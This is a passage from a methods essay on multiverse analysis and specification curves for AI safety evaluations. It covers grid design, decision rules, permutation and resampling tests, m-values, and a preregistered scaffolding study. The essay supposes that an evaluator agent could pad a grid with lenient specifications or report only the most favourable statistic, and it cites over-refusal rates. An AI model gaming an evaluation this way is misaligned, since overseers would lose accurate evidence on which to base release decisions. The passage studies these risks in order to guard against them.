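| Requests | Company: 7 of 16. Public: 9 of 16. Experts: 11 of 16 | 4 of 16 groups of three |
| Aggregation | Pooled: 11 of 24. Worse kind: 16 of 24 | 5 of 24 pairs |
| Unreadable verdicts | Left out: 12 of 24. Harmful: 15 of 24 | 3 of 24 pairs |

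The number of attempts matters most by far, but choices can also interact. All 12 specifications pass with the lenient judge and one attempt, and all 12 fail with the strict judge and five attempts. The other three choices affect the verdict only in the remaining half of the grid.

An evaluator who started from one specification and varied one choice at a time could miss interactions between choices. When Simson and colleagues analysed how the design of their models affected fairness, the most important choice explained 37.5% of the variation in fairness by itself, and its interaction with one other choice explained another 31.3%.

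Some of the differences in the grid could be due to chance. Two equally difficult sets of 200 requests will often give rates a point or two apart. The evaluator should rerun a few specifications unchanged, as Fogliato and colleagues did, and disregard differences no larger than those between the reruns.

#### What the grid costs

All 48 specifications can be computed from one set of answers and labels. The target model answers 3 × 200 requests five times each, for a total of 3,000 answers, and the one-attempt specifications use the first of the five. Two judges label every answer, producing 6,000 labels. Changing the treatment of unreadable verdicts or the aggregation rule only requires recalculating from the stored labels.

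At the earlier prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, an answer of 900 tokens to a 100-token request costs 3.7 cents to produce and 1.2 cents to label. The whole grid costs about $110 for answers and $72 for labels, or $182 in total. Starting over for each specification would cost about $1,400 and would add noise to every comparison, because no two specifications would share answers.

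Other evaluations allow less reuse. Changing the simulated user changes the target model's input, so the evaluator needs new conversations. Fogliato and colleagues built software that saves the output of each stage, so researchers can rerun only the stages that a change affects. When each trial takes human experts several days, as in Anthropic's test of virus protocols, an evaluator can usually vary only the scoring.

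A grid can also be too large to run in full. Simson and colleagues found that a random 1% of their models was enough to identify the most important design choices almost exactly (a correlation of 0.996 with the full analysis), though it ranked the minor ones poorly.

### Padding the grid

Choosing which specifications go in the grid gives the evaluator the same freedom as choosing a single specification. Suppose a grid drawn up in good faith has 20 specifications and the model fails 8 of them, or 40%. If the evaluator agent adds 30 lenient specifications, which it can write in minutes, and the model passes them all, the failure rate drops to 8 out of 50, or 16%. The agent has hidden nothing, and a reviewer might accept each of the 30 if shown it alone.

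The same thing can happen by accident. Someone who knows that a judge's wording matters might replace the lenient judge in the 48-cell grid with three slightly different wordings of it. If all three give the same labels, the grid grows to 96 specifications, and the share that fail drops from 56% to 49%. The median rate drops from 5.3% to 4.6%, which is below the threshold. Giving each wording a third of the weight would undo both drops, but then somebody has to decide which specifications are copies of one another.

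Leaving out demanding specifications can skew a multiverse as much as adding lenient ones. Honest researchers can also disagree about which specifications belong in the grid. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe a dispute over teenagers' use of digital technology. One team ran a large multiverse on three datasets and found that any link with well-being was small. A second team objected to some of the choices, built its own grid from the same datasets and found a substantial negative link between social media use and girls' well-being.

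Bertran and colleagues, whose AI analysts produced thousands of analyses, list selectively choosing which analyses to include in a multiverse as a persistent problem with such methods. Fogliato and colleagues similarly admit that editing an audit's specification "does not remove degrees of freedom; it relocates them".

### Admitting only interchangeable options

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, propose a stricter rule for which options to include. They worry that poor options will outnumber good ones. If researchers treat five two-option choices as arbitrary when one option in each is better, the grid becomes 32 times larger and the justified specifications make up only 3% of it.

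They demonstrated this with simulated data on 300 people in which inflammation had a true effect of 0.20 on depression. Across 1,216 ordinary-looking specifications, the median estimate was 0.01. Half of the specifications adjusted for fatigue, which was a mistake because both inflammation and depression caused fatigue in the simulation. A researcher who trusted the median would have concluded that inflammation had no effect.

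Del Giudice and Gangestad would therefore put options in the same grid only if they are interchangeable, meaning that they measure the same thing about equally well and estimate the same effect with similar precision. If one option is clearly better, researchers should use it. If nobody knows whether the options are interchangeable or which is better, researchers should run a separate grid for each and treat the results as exploratory. Under this rule, the 30 lenient versions would need evidence that they detect harm as well as the original 20 do.

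The rule works well for two benchmarks that measure different harms, such as AgentHarm (harmful requests from the user) and AgentDojo (planted instructions), because it keeps them in separate grids. In a combined grid, the average of GPT-5.4's very good score on the first and its very bad reported score on the second would describe neither risk, and an evaluator could make the model look safer by adding variants of AgentHarm.

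The rule is less helpful for AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which both test planted instructions but put GPT-5.4 at opposite extremes. The benchmarks are evidently not interchangeable, but that doesn't show which is the better guide to real attacks. Under the rule, the company should run two exploratory grids, but it still has to decide whether to release the model.

Applied strictly, the rule would also break up most of the 48-cell grid. One attempt and five attempts represent different attackers, and the two judges use different definitions of harm. Pooling measures overall harm, while taking the worse kind is a way to find a weak spot. Counting unreadable verdicts as harmful should give a higher rate than leaving them out. Only the request sets might be interchangeable, but the experts' requests look harder than the rest. Rohrer and colleagues expect uncertain cases to be common in social science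 too, and note that a separate grid for each makes the analysis harder to run and read.

Short and colleagues distinguish a defensible multiverse, in which each specification can stand alone, from a narrower one whose specifications are also interchangeable. Someone who wants to know how dangerous the model is needs the narrower one, but an auditor who suspects selective reporting should use the broader one, because it shows how much room an evaluator had to choose a result.

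#### Who decides what is interchangeable

Del Giudice and Gangestad anticipate the objection that their rule lets researchers exclude whatever they dislike. They reply that researchers must justify each decision in detail, with evidence or theory, and can't just declare two options equivalent. Rohrer and colleagues are less confident, and warn that without preregistration, researchers may classify options by whether those options support the desired result. The worry is greater with an evaluator agent, which can produce a plausible justification for either classification.

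One way to limit this is to restrict the evidence. In their simulated study, Del Giudice and Gangestad checked a doubtful measure of inflammation against the other inflammation measures, never against depression, the outcome they wanted to explain. An evaluator could likewise exclude a judge because it disagrees with experts on a separate set of labelled answers, but not because of the score it gives the target model.

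Another option is to let other people draw up the grid. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) describes a procedure for this and argues that it makes the method more objective. For a safety evaluation, the contributors should include people who would like the model to fail, since a panel chosen by the developer could share the developer's preference for lenient tests.

### From a spread of results to a decision

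Once the grid is settled, the company has to use the 48 rates to decide whether to release the model. Steegen and colleagues deliberately set no threshold for calling a result robust, which suits a method meant to expose uncertainty, so the company needs its own rule. It could use the median, the share of specifications that fail, or the worst result.

The median of the 48 rates is 5.3%, so the model narrowly fails. Under this rule, one unusual judge can't decide the outcome, and if the options really are interchangeable, their errors should partly cancel out. But the median depends on how many versions of each option the grid contains. Without the outside experts' requests, it would be 4.8% and the model would pass. The median can also hide serious failures, because it can be acceptable even when nearly half of the specifications give rates far above the limit.

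An evaluator who picked one specification at random would have a 56% chance of failing the model, because that is the share of specifications that fail it. Steegen and colleagues similarly suggest interpreting the average *p*-value in a multiverse as the result of a preregistered study with randomly chosen conditions. Readers can use the share to judge how easily the evaluator could have reported the opposite verdict. However, a rate of 5.1% counts the same as one of 15.0%, and there is no obvious cutoff above which the share is too high.

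Readers may also mistake the share for the probability that the model is unsafe. Rohrer and colleagues, drawing on a survey of how researchers present multiverses, call this an "illusion of probability". The specifications aren't equally likely to be right, and many share the same data. In the invented grid, all 16 specifications for one request set use the same pool of answers, so they are far from 16 independent pieces of evidence.

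There are three arguments for using the worst result, here 15.0%. First, in an alternative that Rohrer and colleagues describe, any result that occurs even once is a possible answer if every specification is justified. Second, releasing a dangerous model may do far more harm than delaying a safe one. Third, an evaluator cannot improve the worst result by adding lenient versions.

The main objection is that every model will fail once the grid is large enough. Adding a specification can worsen the worst result but never improve it. Noise is part of the problem. A model with a true rate of 4% would fail at least one of 20 independent tests of 200 requests 98% of the time. With 2,000 requests per test, that probability falls to about 20%. More requests don't correct for an overly strict judge, though. Almost any model would fail a grid that included the old ForbiddenQuestions scorer, for example.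 The rule also gives the developer a reason to keep the grid small and leave out difficult tests.

A sensible compromise is to use the median among nearly interchangeable options and to require a pass on every question the release decision depends on. In the invented grid, the number of attempts and the definition of harm most clearly change the question. Splitting the grid by those two choices gives four groups of 12 specifications.

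| Median harmful rate | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Five attempts | 6.3% | 9.1% |

Under either definition of harm, the model is within the limit for someone who asks once and over it for someone who keeps trying. The company could hold the model back, or it could limit repeated requests and test again. The remaining choices within each group aren't perfectly interchangeable. With the strict judge and one attempt, the model passes only weakly, because 5 of the 12 specifications fail.

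This rule is harder to manipulate than the other three. Adding near-copies of an option to a group whose members already give similar results has little effect, and an extra rewording can't by itself make a safe model fail. But the rule depends on who defines the groups, so someone other than the evaluator agent should define them before any results exist.

A company that only wants to know whether a new model is safer than the last can compare the two within each specification. Fogliato and colleagues advise against treating a difference as decisive if reasonable changes to the evaluation produce a larger shift. In their audit, changing only the judge moved one model's rate by 15 points.

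## Reading and testing a specification curve

A table can hold the 48 rates in the invented grid, but some multiverse analyses produce thousands of results, which are too many for a table. A specification curve shows them all in one chart. *Specification Curve Analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) describes both the chart and a statistical test of all its results together.

### The two halves of the chart

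The upper half of the plot has one dot per specification, ordered from the lowest result to the highest, usually with a confidence interval around each dot. The lower half has a row for each option, and a mark directly below a dot means that the specification used that option. This table is a small version with seven of the 48 specifications.

| Position in the order | 1 | 14 | 21 | 27 | 31 | 43 | 48 |
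|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful rate** | 1.5% | 3.6% | 4.6% | 6.0% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 15.0% |
| One attempt | ● | | | ● | | | |
| Five attempts | | ● | ● | | ● | ● | ● |
| Lenient judge | ● | ● | ● | | ● | | |
| Strict judge | | | | ● | | ● | ● |
| Company's requests | ● | ● | | | | | |
| Public requests | | | ● | ● | ● | ● | |
| Experts' requests | | | | | | | ● |
| Unreadable left out | ● | ● | ● | | | ● | |
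| Unreadable harmful | | | | ● | ● | | ● |
| Pooled | ● | ● | ● | | ● | | |
| Worse kind | | | | ● | | ● | ● |

If the marks in a row cluster at one end, the choice that row represents probably matters. In the full chart, the model passes under the first 21 specifications, and 19 of those use one attempt. It fails under the other 27, and 22 of those use five attempts. The specifications that leave out unreadable verdicts are spread more evenly, with 12 among the 21 passes and 12 among the 27 failures.

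Large charts usually leave out most of the dots. In one example with 1,728 specifications, Simonsohn and colleagues drew the 100 most extreme plus a random 200 of the rest, so a third of the dots came from the most extreme 6% of results. In their supplement, they suggest replacing the marks with a moving average that shows the share of neighbouring specifications that used each option. Bertran and colleagues drew a curve from their AI analysts' runs and coloured each dot by the analyst's verdict, so readers can check whether the verdicts vary with the estimates.

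A flat curve means the choices hardly affect the result. If it is flat at 2%, the model passes under every specification, though all the judges may be missing the same harmful answers. If the curve slopes but stays on one side of the threshold, the choices change the size of the result but not the verdict. If it crosses the threshold, the verdict depends on the choices, and the rows below the crossing show which ones. The curve for the 48 specifications crosses between the 21st and 22nd dots, where the rate rises from 4.6% to 5.1%.

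The slope of a specification curve can mislead, because sorting makes any set of different numbers rise. Suppose an evaluator tests a model with a true rate of 4% on 48 independent sets of 200 requests, using the same specification each time. The sorted rates will typically run from about 1% to about 7% and cross the threshold by chance. A reader therefore needs to know what curve chance would produce.

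### Testing the whole curve

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015), a working-paper version of the article, demonstrates the test on a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. Five decisions, such as which outlying storms to drop and what to control for, gave 1,728 reasonable specifications. Of these, 1,704 estimated that feminine names led to more deaths, with a median of 1.63 extra deaths per storm, but only 37 estimates were statistically significant.

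The test has five steps.

1. Summarise the real curve in a few numbers, such as the median effect, the share of estimates with the same sign, and the share that are also significant.
2. Remove any real effect by shuffling the names among the hurricanes. Each storm keeps its deaths, damage and year but gets another storm's name.
3. Run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data and compute the same numbers.
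4. Repeat many times (here 500).
5. Count how often a shuffled curve is at least as extreme as the real one.

At least 37 estimates were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets, so *p* = 425/500 = 0.85. The *p*-value was 0.46 for the median effect and 0.16 for the agreement on sign, so none of the three tests provides evidence that names matter.

If the specifications were independent, 1,704 of the 1,728 would practically never agree on sign by chance, but they all use the same storms. If a few deadly storms happen to have feminine names, nearly every specification will show the same pattern. Running each shuffled dataset through all 1,728 specifications accounts for this dependence, which is why the shuffling is necessary.

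The working paper has a more successful case, a field experiment in which researchers applied for jobs with fictitious résumés. Applicants with distinctively Black names got fewer calls back in all 90 specifications, with a median difference of 3.1 percentage points, and 85 of the results were significant. Tests of the median and of the number of significant results both gave *p* < 0.002. The test of whether all the results had the same sign gave *p* = 0.125, because about a quarter of the shuffled datasets also had the same sign in every specification, and the calculation counts each tie as half.

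A second claim from the experiment, that Black applicants gained less from a better résumé, had *p*-values of 0.03 for the median, 0.13 for sign and 0.16 for the number of significant results. An evaluator agent that saw all three could report the median result alone, so a preregistration should say which statistic will be used.

The test also works with some faulty specifications. In a simulation in the 2020 supplement, the data broke the assumptions of five regressions, and each gave a false positive more than 40% of the time. The joint test did so about 5% of the time. It runs the same faulty regressions on the real data and on the data without an effect, so their excess false positives appear on both sides of the comparison.

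It is less clear what the analyst may shuffle. The hurricane test assumes that any storm could have had any name, but all storms before 1979 had names of one gender, according to the supplement. A stricter test would shuffle names only among storms from the same period.

AI agents ran into a similar dispute in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), where they built specification grids for ten published studies. One study concerned a policy that began on a single date, and all 216 specifications gave a positive effect. The agents tested the curve by reassigning the policy's start to each of 172 other dates, and got *p* = 0.035 for the median. With a previous set of dates, the curve hadn't been significant (*p* = 0.09 and 0.12 on two statistics). The agents had a good reason to change the set, since many of its dates were close enough to the real one to pick up the policy's effect.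 A model from outside the team then objected that calendar dates aren't interchangeable. Gao and Xiao call their result "one defensible ruling".

### Changing the test for a safety limit

Shuffling can't test a single model's harmful rate, because 12 harmful answers out of 200 make 6% in any order. The null hypothesis also has to change, because "no effect" would mean a harmful rate of zero, which one harmful answer disproves. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the same null hypothesis as the earlier one-sided test, that the failure rate is at or above the limit.

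The evaluator can resample the requests instead of shuffling. From each set of 200 requests, the evaluator draws 200 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn request keeps all its answers and labels, which preserves the dependence between specifications. The evaluator then recomputes the rates and their median, and repeats the draw and the calculation several thousand times. The spread of the medians shows how much the result could have varied by chance with the choice of requests.

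In the invented grid, the 12 specifications with the lenient judge and one attempt had a median of 3.0%. If the resampled medians have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, this is 2.2 standard deviations below the 5% limit. A model exactly at the limit would score that low about 1.3% of the time, so this group passes. With the strict judge, the median was 4.5%. If its standard deviation is 1.1 points, a model at the limit would score that low about a third of the time, so the test is inconclusive.

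#### Requests, attempts and judges

The evaluator should resample the units that the claim generalizes over. For a claim about dangerous requests in general, those units are requests, or whole templates if the benchmark paraphrases each template many times. Each resampled request should keep all its original answers. If one of a request's five answers is harmful and the evaluator also resamples the answers, the harmful one will drop out about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the model will look safer than it is.

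Judges are harder to resample, because two judges chosen by the evaluator aren't a random sample of anything. Feng and colleagues measure the judge's errors on a small set of answers that people have labelled, and move the limit to match:

adjusted limit = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × limit,

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags wrongly.

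Suppose people label 100 answers as harmful and 500 as harmless. The lenient judge flags 70 of the harmful answers and 1 of the harmless ones, so its limit is 0.002 + 0.698 × 0.05, or 3.7%. The strict judge flags 90 harmful answers and 5 harmless ones, so its limit is 5.5%. The lenient judge's median of 3.0% is now much closer to its limit, and a model at the limit would score that low about 22% of the time, compared with about 19% for the strict judge. The lenient judge's result is therefore no longer a pass, and both results are inconclusive. Correcting each judge's median for its errors also gives nearly the same true rate, 4.0% for the lenient judge and 3.9% for the strict one.

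Feng and colleagues widen the margin further because the judge's error rates are estimates. In this case, that adjustment raises the lenient judge's standard deviation only from 0.9 to about 0.95 points, although one wrong flag in 500 is weak evidence for an error rate. The labelled answers must also resemble the target model's answers. If the judges disagree because they define harm differently, someone still has to choose which definition the human labellers use.

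#### At least one specification, or all of them

*Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (Vesely and Andreella, 2026) points out that the test for a specification curve only establishes whether at least one specification has an effect. Such a test would be nearly useless for a safety claim, because rejecting the hypothesis that the rate is 5% or more under every specification would only show that the rate is below 5% under at least one. An evaluator can arrange that by including a lenient judge.

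Their own method also gives a minimum number of specifications that have an effect and identifies which ones, while keeping the overall error rate at the chosen level. It can handle clustered data, such as several answers to one request, and they say it extends to one-sided tests against values other than zero. An evaluator could in principle adapt it to report, for example, that the rate is below 5% under at least 15 of the 48 specifications, and to list those specifications.

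If the company requires a pass under every specification, the null hypothesis becomes that the rate is 5% or more under at least one. The model passes only if it passes a separate one-sided test under each. This requires no correction for the number of tests, because an unsafe model would have to pass by luck under a specification where its rate is 5% or more, and the chance of that is at most 5%. However, safe models fail more often as more specifications are added.

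An evaluator can use shuffling to test whether two models differ. For each request, the evaluator swaps the two models' answers with probability one half, then recomputes the differences under every specification. Showing that the new model is as safe as the old one still requires an equivalence test.

### The m-value

A reader often has one reported result and wants to know where it would fall on the curve. Miao and colleagues, whose agents reached opposite conclusions after reading opposite beliefs, proposed the m-value to measure this. Let *A* be one complete analysis, *T*(*A*) its result on the data at hand, and *t*₀ the reported result. Π is a declared distribution, which states how likely an analyst is to choose each defensible analysis. With *A* drawn from Π,

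*m*(*t*₀; Π) = 2 × min{Pr[*T*(*A*) ≤ *t*₀], Pr[*T*(*A*) ≥ *t*₀]}.

An m-value is like a *p*-value, except that the data stay fixed and the choice of analysis varies, rather than the reverse. If an analyst picked an analysis at random from Π, the m-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it would be below 0.05 about 5% of the time. A result with a small *p* and a small *m* is statistically significant, but only under an unusual analysis.

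Suppose an evaluator agent reports a harmful rate of 2.0% for the model in the grid. Because the concern is that this rate is too low, only the lower tail matters, and it doesn't need doubling. Three of the 48 specifications give 2.0% or less. If Π weights all 48 equally, *m* is 3/48, or about 0.06.

All three of those specifications use one attempt. *m* rises to 0.11 if Π gives one-attempt specifications 90% of the total weight, and falls to 0.01 if it gives them 10%. The same reported rate can look ordinary or suspicious depending on Π, so readers need to know which Π the evaluator declared and when.

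#### Agents as a source of analyses

Nobody knows how likely real analysts are to choose each analysis, so Miao and colleagues used the choices of AI agents as the distribution, a method they call Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, they pooled every analysis logged by the 40 agents with a stated belief and by 20 agents without one. An AI review then removed the analyses with serious errors, leaving 4,392 of about 6,000. The whole set cost about $100.

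The middle 95% of these analyses had *Z* statistics from −5.3 (a strongly significant negative effect) to 2.9 (a significant positive one). Their effect sizes spanned an interval 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis (0.040 against 0.014). For this question, the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than the sampling of survey respondents.

Miao and colleagues then calculated an m-value for each of 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the teams had chosen at random from the agents' distribution, 5% of their analyses would have been in its most extreme 5%. Instead, 13.5% were, and 1.8% were in the most extreme 1%. Among statistically significant analyses, 40% of the humans' were in the most extreme 5%, compared with 16.7% of the agents'.

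They interpret this as consistent with substantial selective reporting. The same pattern would appear if people use sound methods that agents seldom try, and about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that no agent had used. The *p*-values for the overall mismatch (around 10⁻¹⁰) are also too small, because the test treats 897 analyses from 42 teams as independent.

The agents' analyses are clustered in the same way. An m-value of 0.05 would have a standard error of about 0.005 if all 4,392 analyses were independent, and about 0.04 if each of the 60 runs counted as only one analysis. Miao and colleagues therefore resample whole runs when they calculate uncertainty.

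#### Blind spots

An m-value can't reflect analyses that the agents never think of. Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude agents stock-market data similar to the data in an earlier study of human teams. All 150 fitted a straight-line trend, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of the human teams had chosen. The wording of the task may have encouraged this, since the agents were asked for an average change per year.

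Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, criticise Miao and colleagues for giving their agents a fixed list of seven kinds of choice to vary. A fixed list can miss choices that nobody anticipated, which makes the uncertainty look smaller than it is. Balaji and colleagues note that when Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' decisions with a fixed list, about a third of 1,120 items didn't fit. Miao's seven kinds were broad, though, and included the statistical method, the sample and the construction of new variables, so the agents still had plenty of freedom within them.

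Omitting an option can change the verdict. When Gao and Xiao repeated their assessments with another company's model, the two models agreed on 66% of the options they had both considered and on six of the ten overall verdicts. For one study, the first model controlled for trends in every specification, but the second never proposed that control. Of the specifications without it, 46% supported the published finding, compared with 10% of those with it.

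#### Agreement between agents

Miao and colleagues rebuilt their distribution with Codex and GPT-5.4 in place of Claude Code. The two versions agreed on whether *m* was below 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses. That is well above chance, although two versions that each put a random 13.5% of the analyses below 0.05 would still agree about 77% of the time. The two sets of *m*-values also ranked the analyses similarly (a correlation of 0.93).

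Other questions divide the models more sharply. In Gao and Xiao's market data, trading volume in dollars rose by about 6% a year while the number of shares traded fell by nearly 5%. Most of the 150 Claude agents measured dollars, but 34 of 35 Codex agents counted shares. A report of 5.8% growth would be almost exactly the median among the Claude agents, with an m-value near 1. Only one Codex agent got 5.8%. If that was the highest Codex estimate, the m-value among Codex agents would be about 0.06.

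Agents can agree and still be wrong. Alizadeh and colleagues found that when Claude Code and Codex combined several survey questions into one score, both differed from human teams in the same direction, probably because both used a more uniform set of questions than people did. Agents can also agree by copying. When Gao and Xiao showed their agents the five top-rated reports, the spread of results within some groups shrank by 80–99%. But when measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

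#### Typical results and unusual ones

A result near the middle of the distribution can be wrong. In one of Gao and Xiao's ten studies, 91 of 192 specifications (47%) gave a significant result supporting the published effect. But 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the action that was supposed to cause it, and any one of those 90 could have had an unremarkable m-value. Similarly, if every judge in the safety evaluation missed half of the harmful answers, all 48 rates would be too low by about half, but the m-value of the reported 2.0% would still be 0.06.

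The best analysis can be an outlier. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulated study, the median estimate was close to zero even though the effect was real, so an analyst who got the right answer would have looked suspicious. A small m-value is a reason to ask why the evaluator chose that specification. If the evaluator registered it before seeing any results, the small value isn't evidence of selective reporting.

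For failures, an extreme result may matter most. Suppose an expert discovers a new jailbreak that gets harmful help on 60% of requests, while the highest rate in the grid is 15%. The upper-tail m-value is zero, but the company should still fix the weakness before releasing the model.

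## A preregistered safety study with a specification curve

David Gringras applied several of these methods to safety benchmarks in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. He describes what prompted the study in a post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026). In late 2024, government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same mathematics test on the same model and got different results. They traced the difference to how their software read the answers and how many tokens the model could write. Gringras wanted to know how much such details change safety scores. He published his results in February 2026 and a heavily corrected version in October.

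### The design

Gringras tested one model from each of six companies: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Three of his four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and a program reads off the chosen letter. They are BBQ, TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions) and a set of opinion questions that tests for sycophancy. The fourth combines two sets of requests, XSTest and OR-Bench. The model should refuse 125 of these and answer the other 375, which only look harmful. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged those responses.

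Each model answered every question directly and through three scaffolds. The ReAct scaffold lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer for bias, sycophancy and other faults, and the first copy may revise it once. The map-reduce scaffold splits the question into smaller ones, has the model answer each separately, and combines the results.

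Before collecting data, Gringras registered his hypotheses, his scoring rules and an equivalence margin of two percentage points. Software removed traces of the model and scaffold from each response before the judge saw it. After exclusions, 60,112 scored responses remained.

Models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time when used directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. The drops for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold were statistically significant but within the two-point margin. Scores on some individual benchmarks changed much more than these averages did.

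| Change from direct use, in points | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

The multi-agent scaffold is "equivalent" to direct use only because its losses on BBQ roughly cancel its gains elsewhere. A developer who truthfully reported this equivalence would mislead a customer who cares mainly about bias.

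A benchmark's average can hide just as much. Map-reduce hardly changed the average sycophancy score, but the share of questions on which Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The gain on XSTest and OR-Bench comes partly from the mix of requests, three-quarters of which a model should answer. Map-reduce cut GPT-5.2's rate of needless refusals from 57.1% to 37.1%, which improves the score. It also cut Llama 4's rate of refusing harmful requests from 94.4% to 83.2%, which lowers the score but counts for less because fewer of the requests are harmful.

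### Answer format and scoring

Map-reduce lowered scores most on two multiple-choice benchmarks, and Gringras found that its sub-questions usually left out the answer options. When he restored the options, four of the five models he retested recovered 40% to 91% of the loss. This led him to test how much any safety score depends on question format, by giving five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

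| Safe or correct answers | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| General knowledge (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Measured safety was about 5 to 20 points higher on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones, and the format could change the ranking. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model on the multiple-choice questions, scoring 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus 4.6. On the open-ended questions, Opus 4.6 led by 75.0% to 60.0%.

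The experiment can't separate the effect of format from the effect of scoring, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open-ended ones. A lenient judge could produce the same gap. Open-ended scores were lower on the general-knowledge questions, which suggests the judge wasn't lenient about everything, but it used different instructions for each benchmark. The samples are also small, with only 30 questions from TruthfulQA.

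The BBQ gap fell from 16.2 points in the February version to 4.8 in October, which shows how fragile such figures are. BBQ contains some passages that make the answer clear and others where the right answer is that one can't tell. The open-ended score and the score on the clear passages stayed the same between versions. On the unclear passages, the published figures imply that the multiple-choice score rose from about 76% to 97%. This looks like a change in scoring, since the number of responses didn't change. The October version kept the headline of "5 to 20 points", although BBQ had moved from near the top of that range to the bottom.

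Gringras also compared the AI judge with a keyword classifier, which looks for typical refusal phrases. The classifier tended to mistake long, explanatory refusals for partial compliance. It would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, it flagged harmful information in 160 of 407 intermediate answers, while the judge flagged 18. On one set of borderline requests, the classifier's scores for DeepSeek fell by 14.2 points, while the judge's rose by 3.6. Keyword classifiers are common and cost little to run, so an evaluator agent could easily defend using one.

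### How much each choice explains

Benchmark choice accounted for 15.1% of the variation among the individual safe and unsafe labels, and scaffold choice for 0.5%. The benchmark figure largely reflects differences in difficulty. Used directly, the models gave the safe answer 90.8% of the time on BBQ and 33.8% of the time on the sycophancy test. An evaluator who may report just one benchmark can exploit that gap, but the gap wouldn't affect a comparison of models on the same test.

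The interaction between model and benchmark, or how much the models' relative performance changes from one benchmark to another, is more relevant for comparisons. It accounted for 1.9%, slightly more than the overall differences between models (1.5%). The 0.5% for scaffolds is an average, but DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA varied by 47.5 points across the four set-ups.

Gringras then asked whether a single overall safety score would be reliable. He used a generalizability coefficient, which treats the four benchmarks and four set-ups as a sample from many that an evaluator might have picked:

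*G* = *V* / (*V* + *E*).

*V* is the variance of the models' true averages over all possible benchmarks and set-ups, and *E* is the variance that comes from using these particular ones. If *G* is 1, another selection of benchmarks and set-ups would rank the models the same way, and if *G* is 0, the ranking doesn't help predict how they would do on another selection. A value in between is roughly the correlation to expect between the overall scores from two such selections.

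*G* was 0.251. Gringras estimated *V* at about 0.00069, so the models' true averages have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, while the choice of benchmarks and set-ups adds an error of about 4.5 points. He estimates that *G* would rise to 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight set-ups.

The 95% interval is wide, from 0 to 0.879, because the calculation uses only five models. An overall score might therefore be useless or quite good. The coefficient also depends on the analyst's choices. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy test and 0.00 if Gringras keeps the records he later excluded. In February he had reported 0.000 and concluded that no overall score could be reliable. In October he concluded that the data don't support using an overall score for release decisions, which is a weaker and better justified claim.

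Gemini's place in the ranking illustrates the problem. In February it came fifth of six, with an average of 69.5%. Gringras then discovered that an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered the 2,000 sycophancy questions meant for Gemini, and removed those results. Gemini now has the highest average (89.6%), largely because its average no longer includes the hardest benchmark. On Gemini's three remaining benchmarks, Opus 4.6 would average about 94%.

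### The two curves

Gringras listed 29 analytic choices in his registration. His primary specification curve varies three things: which benchmarks to include (all, all but sycophancy, or all but XSTest and OR-Bench), which models to include (all, all but Opus, or all but DeepSeek), and whether to count unreadable answers as unsafe or exclude them. These combine into 18 specifications. Map-reduce significantly lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18, by 27% to 49%.

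All 18 specifications include BBQ and TruthfulQA, the two benchmarks on which map-reduce did badly, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. An evaluator who used only the other two benchmarks would have found that map-reduce raised the safety score by roughly four points. The exploratory curve is broader, with nine choices and 384 specifications. Of the 256 that include map-reduce, 233 (91%) show a significant decline.

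The main estimate for the multi-agent scaffold is a decline of 0.8 points, yet 74.2% of the specifications in the exploratory curve show a significant improvement.

BBQ is the most likely cause. The critic is told to look for bias, and the models seem to respond by saying more often that they can't tell. That is the right answer on the unclear passages, where accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6%, but the wrong one on the clear passages, where it fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. An appendix to the February version lists all 29 choices, including whether to count only the unclear passages. The primary curve doesn't include that option, which would move the overall change from −0.8 points to about +2.2, also outside the equivalence margin.

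This can't be the whole explanation, because one option of a two-way choice covers only half of a full grid. The exploratory curve also uses five models instead of six. If the missing one is Mistral, the average change is only about −0.2 points before any other choice is made, so a small shift would make it positive. Gringras doesn't list the nine choices in the paper, so this explanation is an inference.

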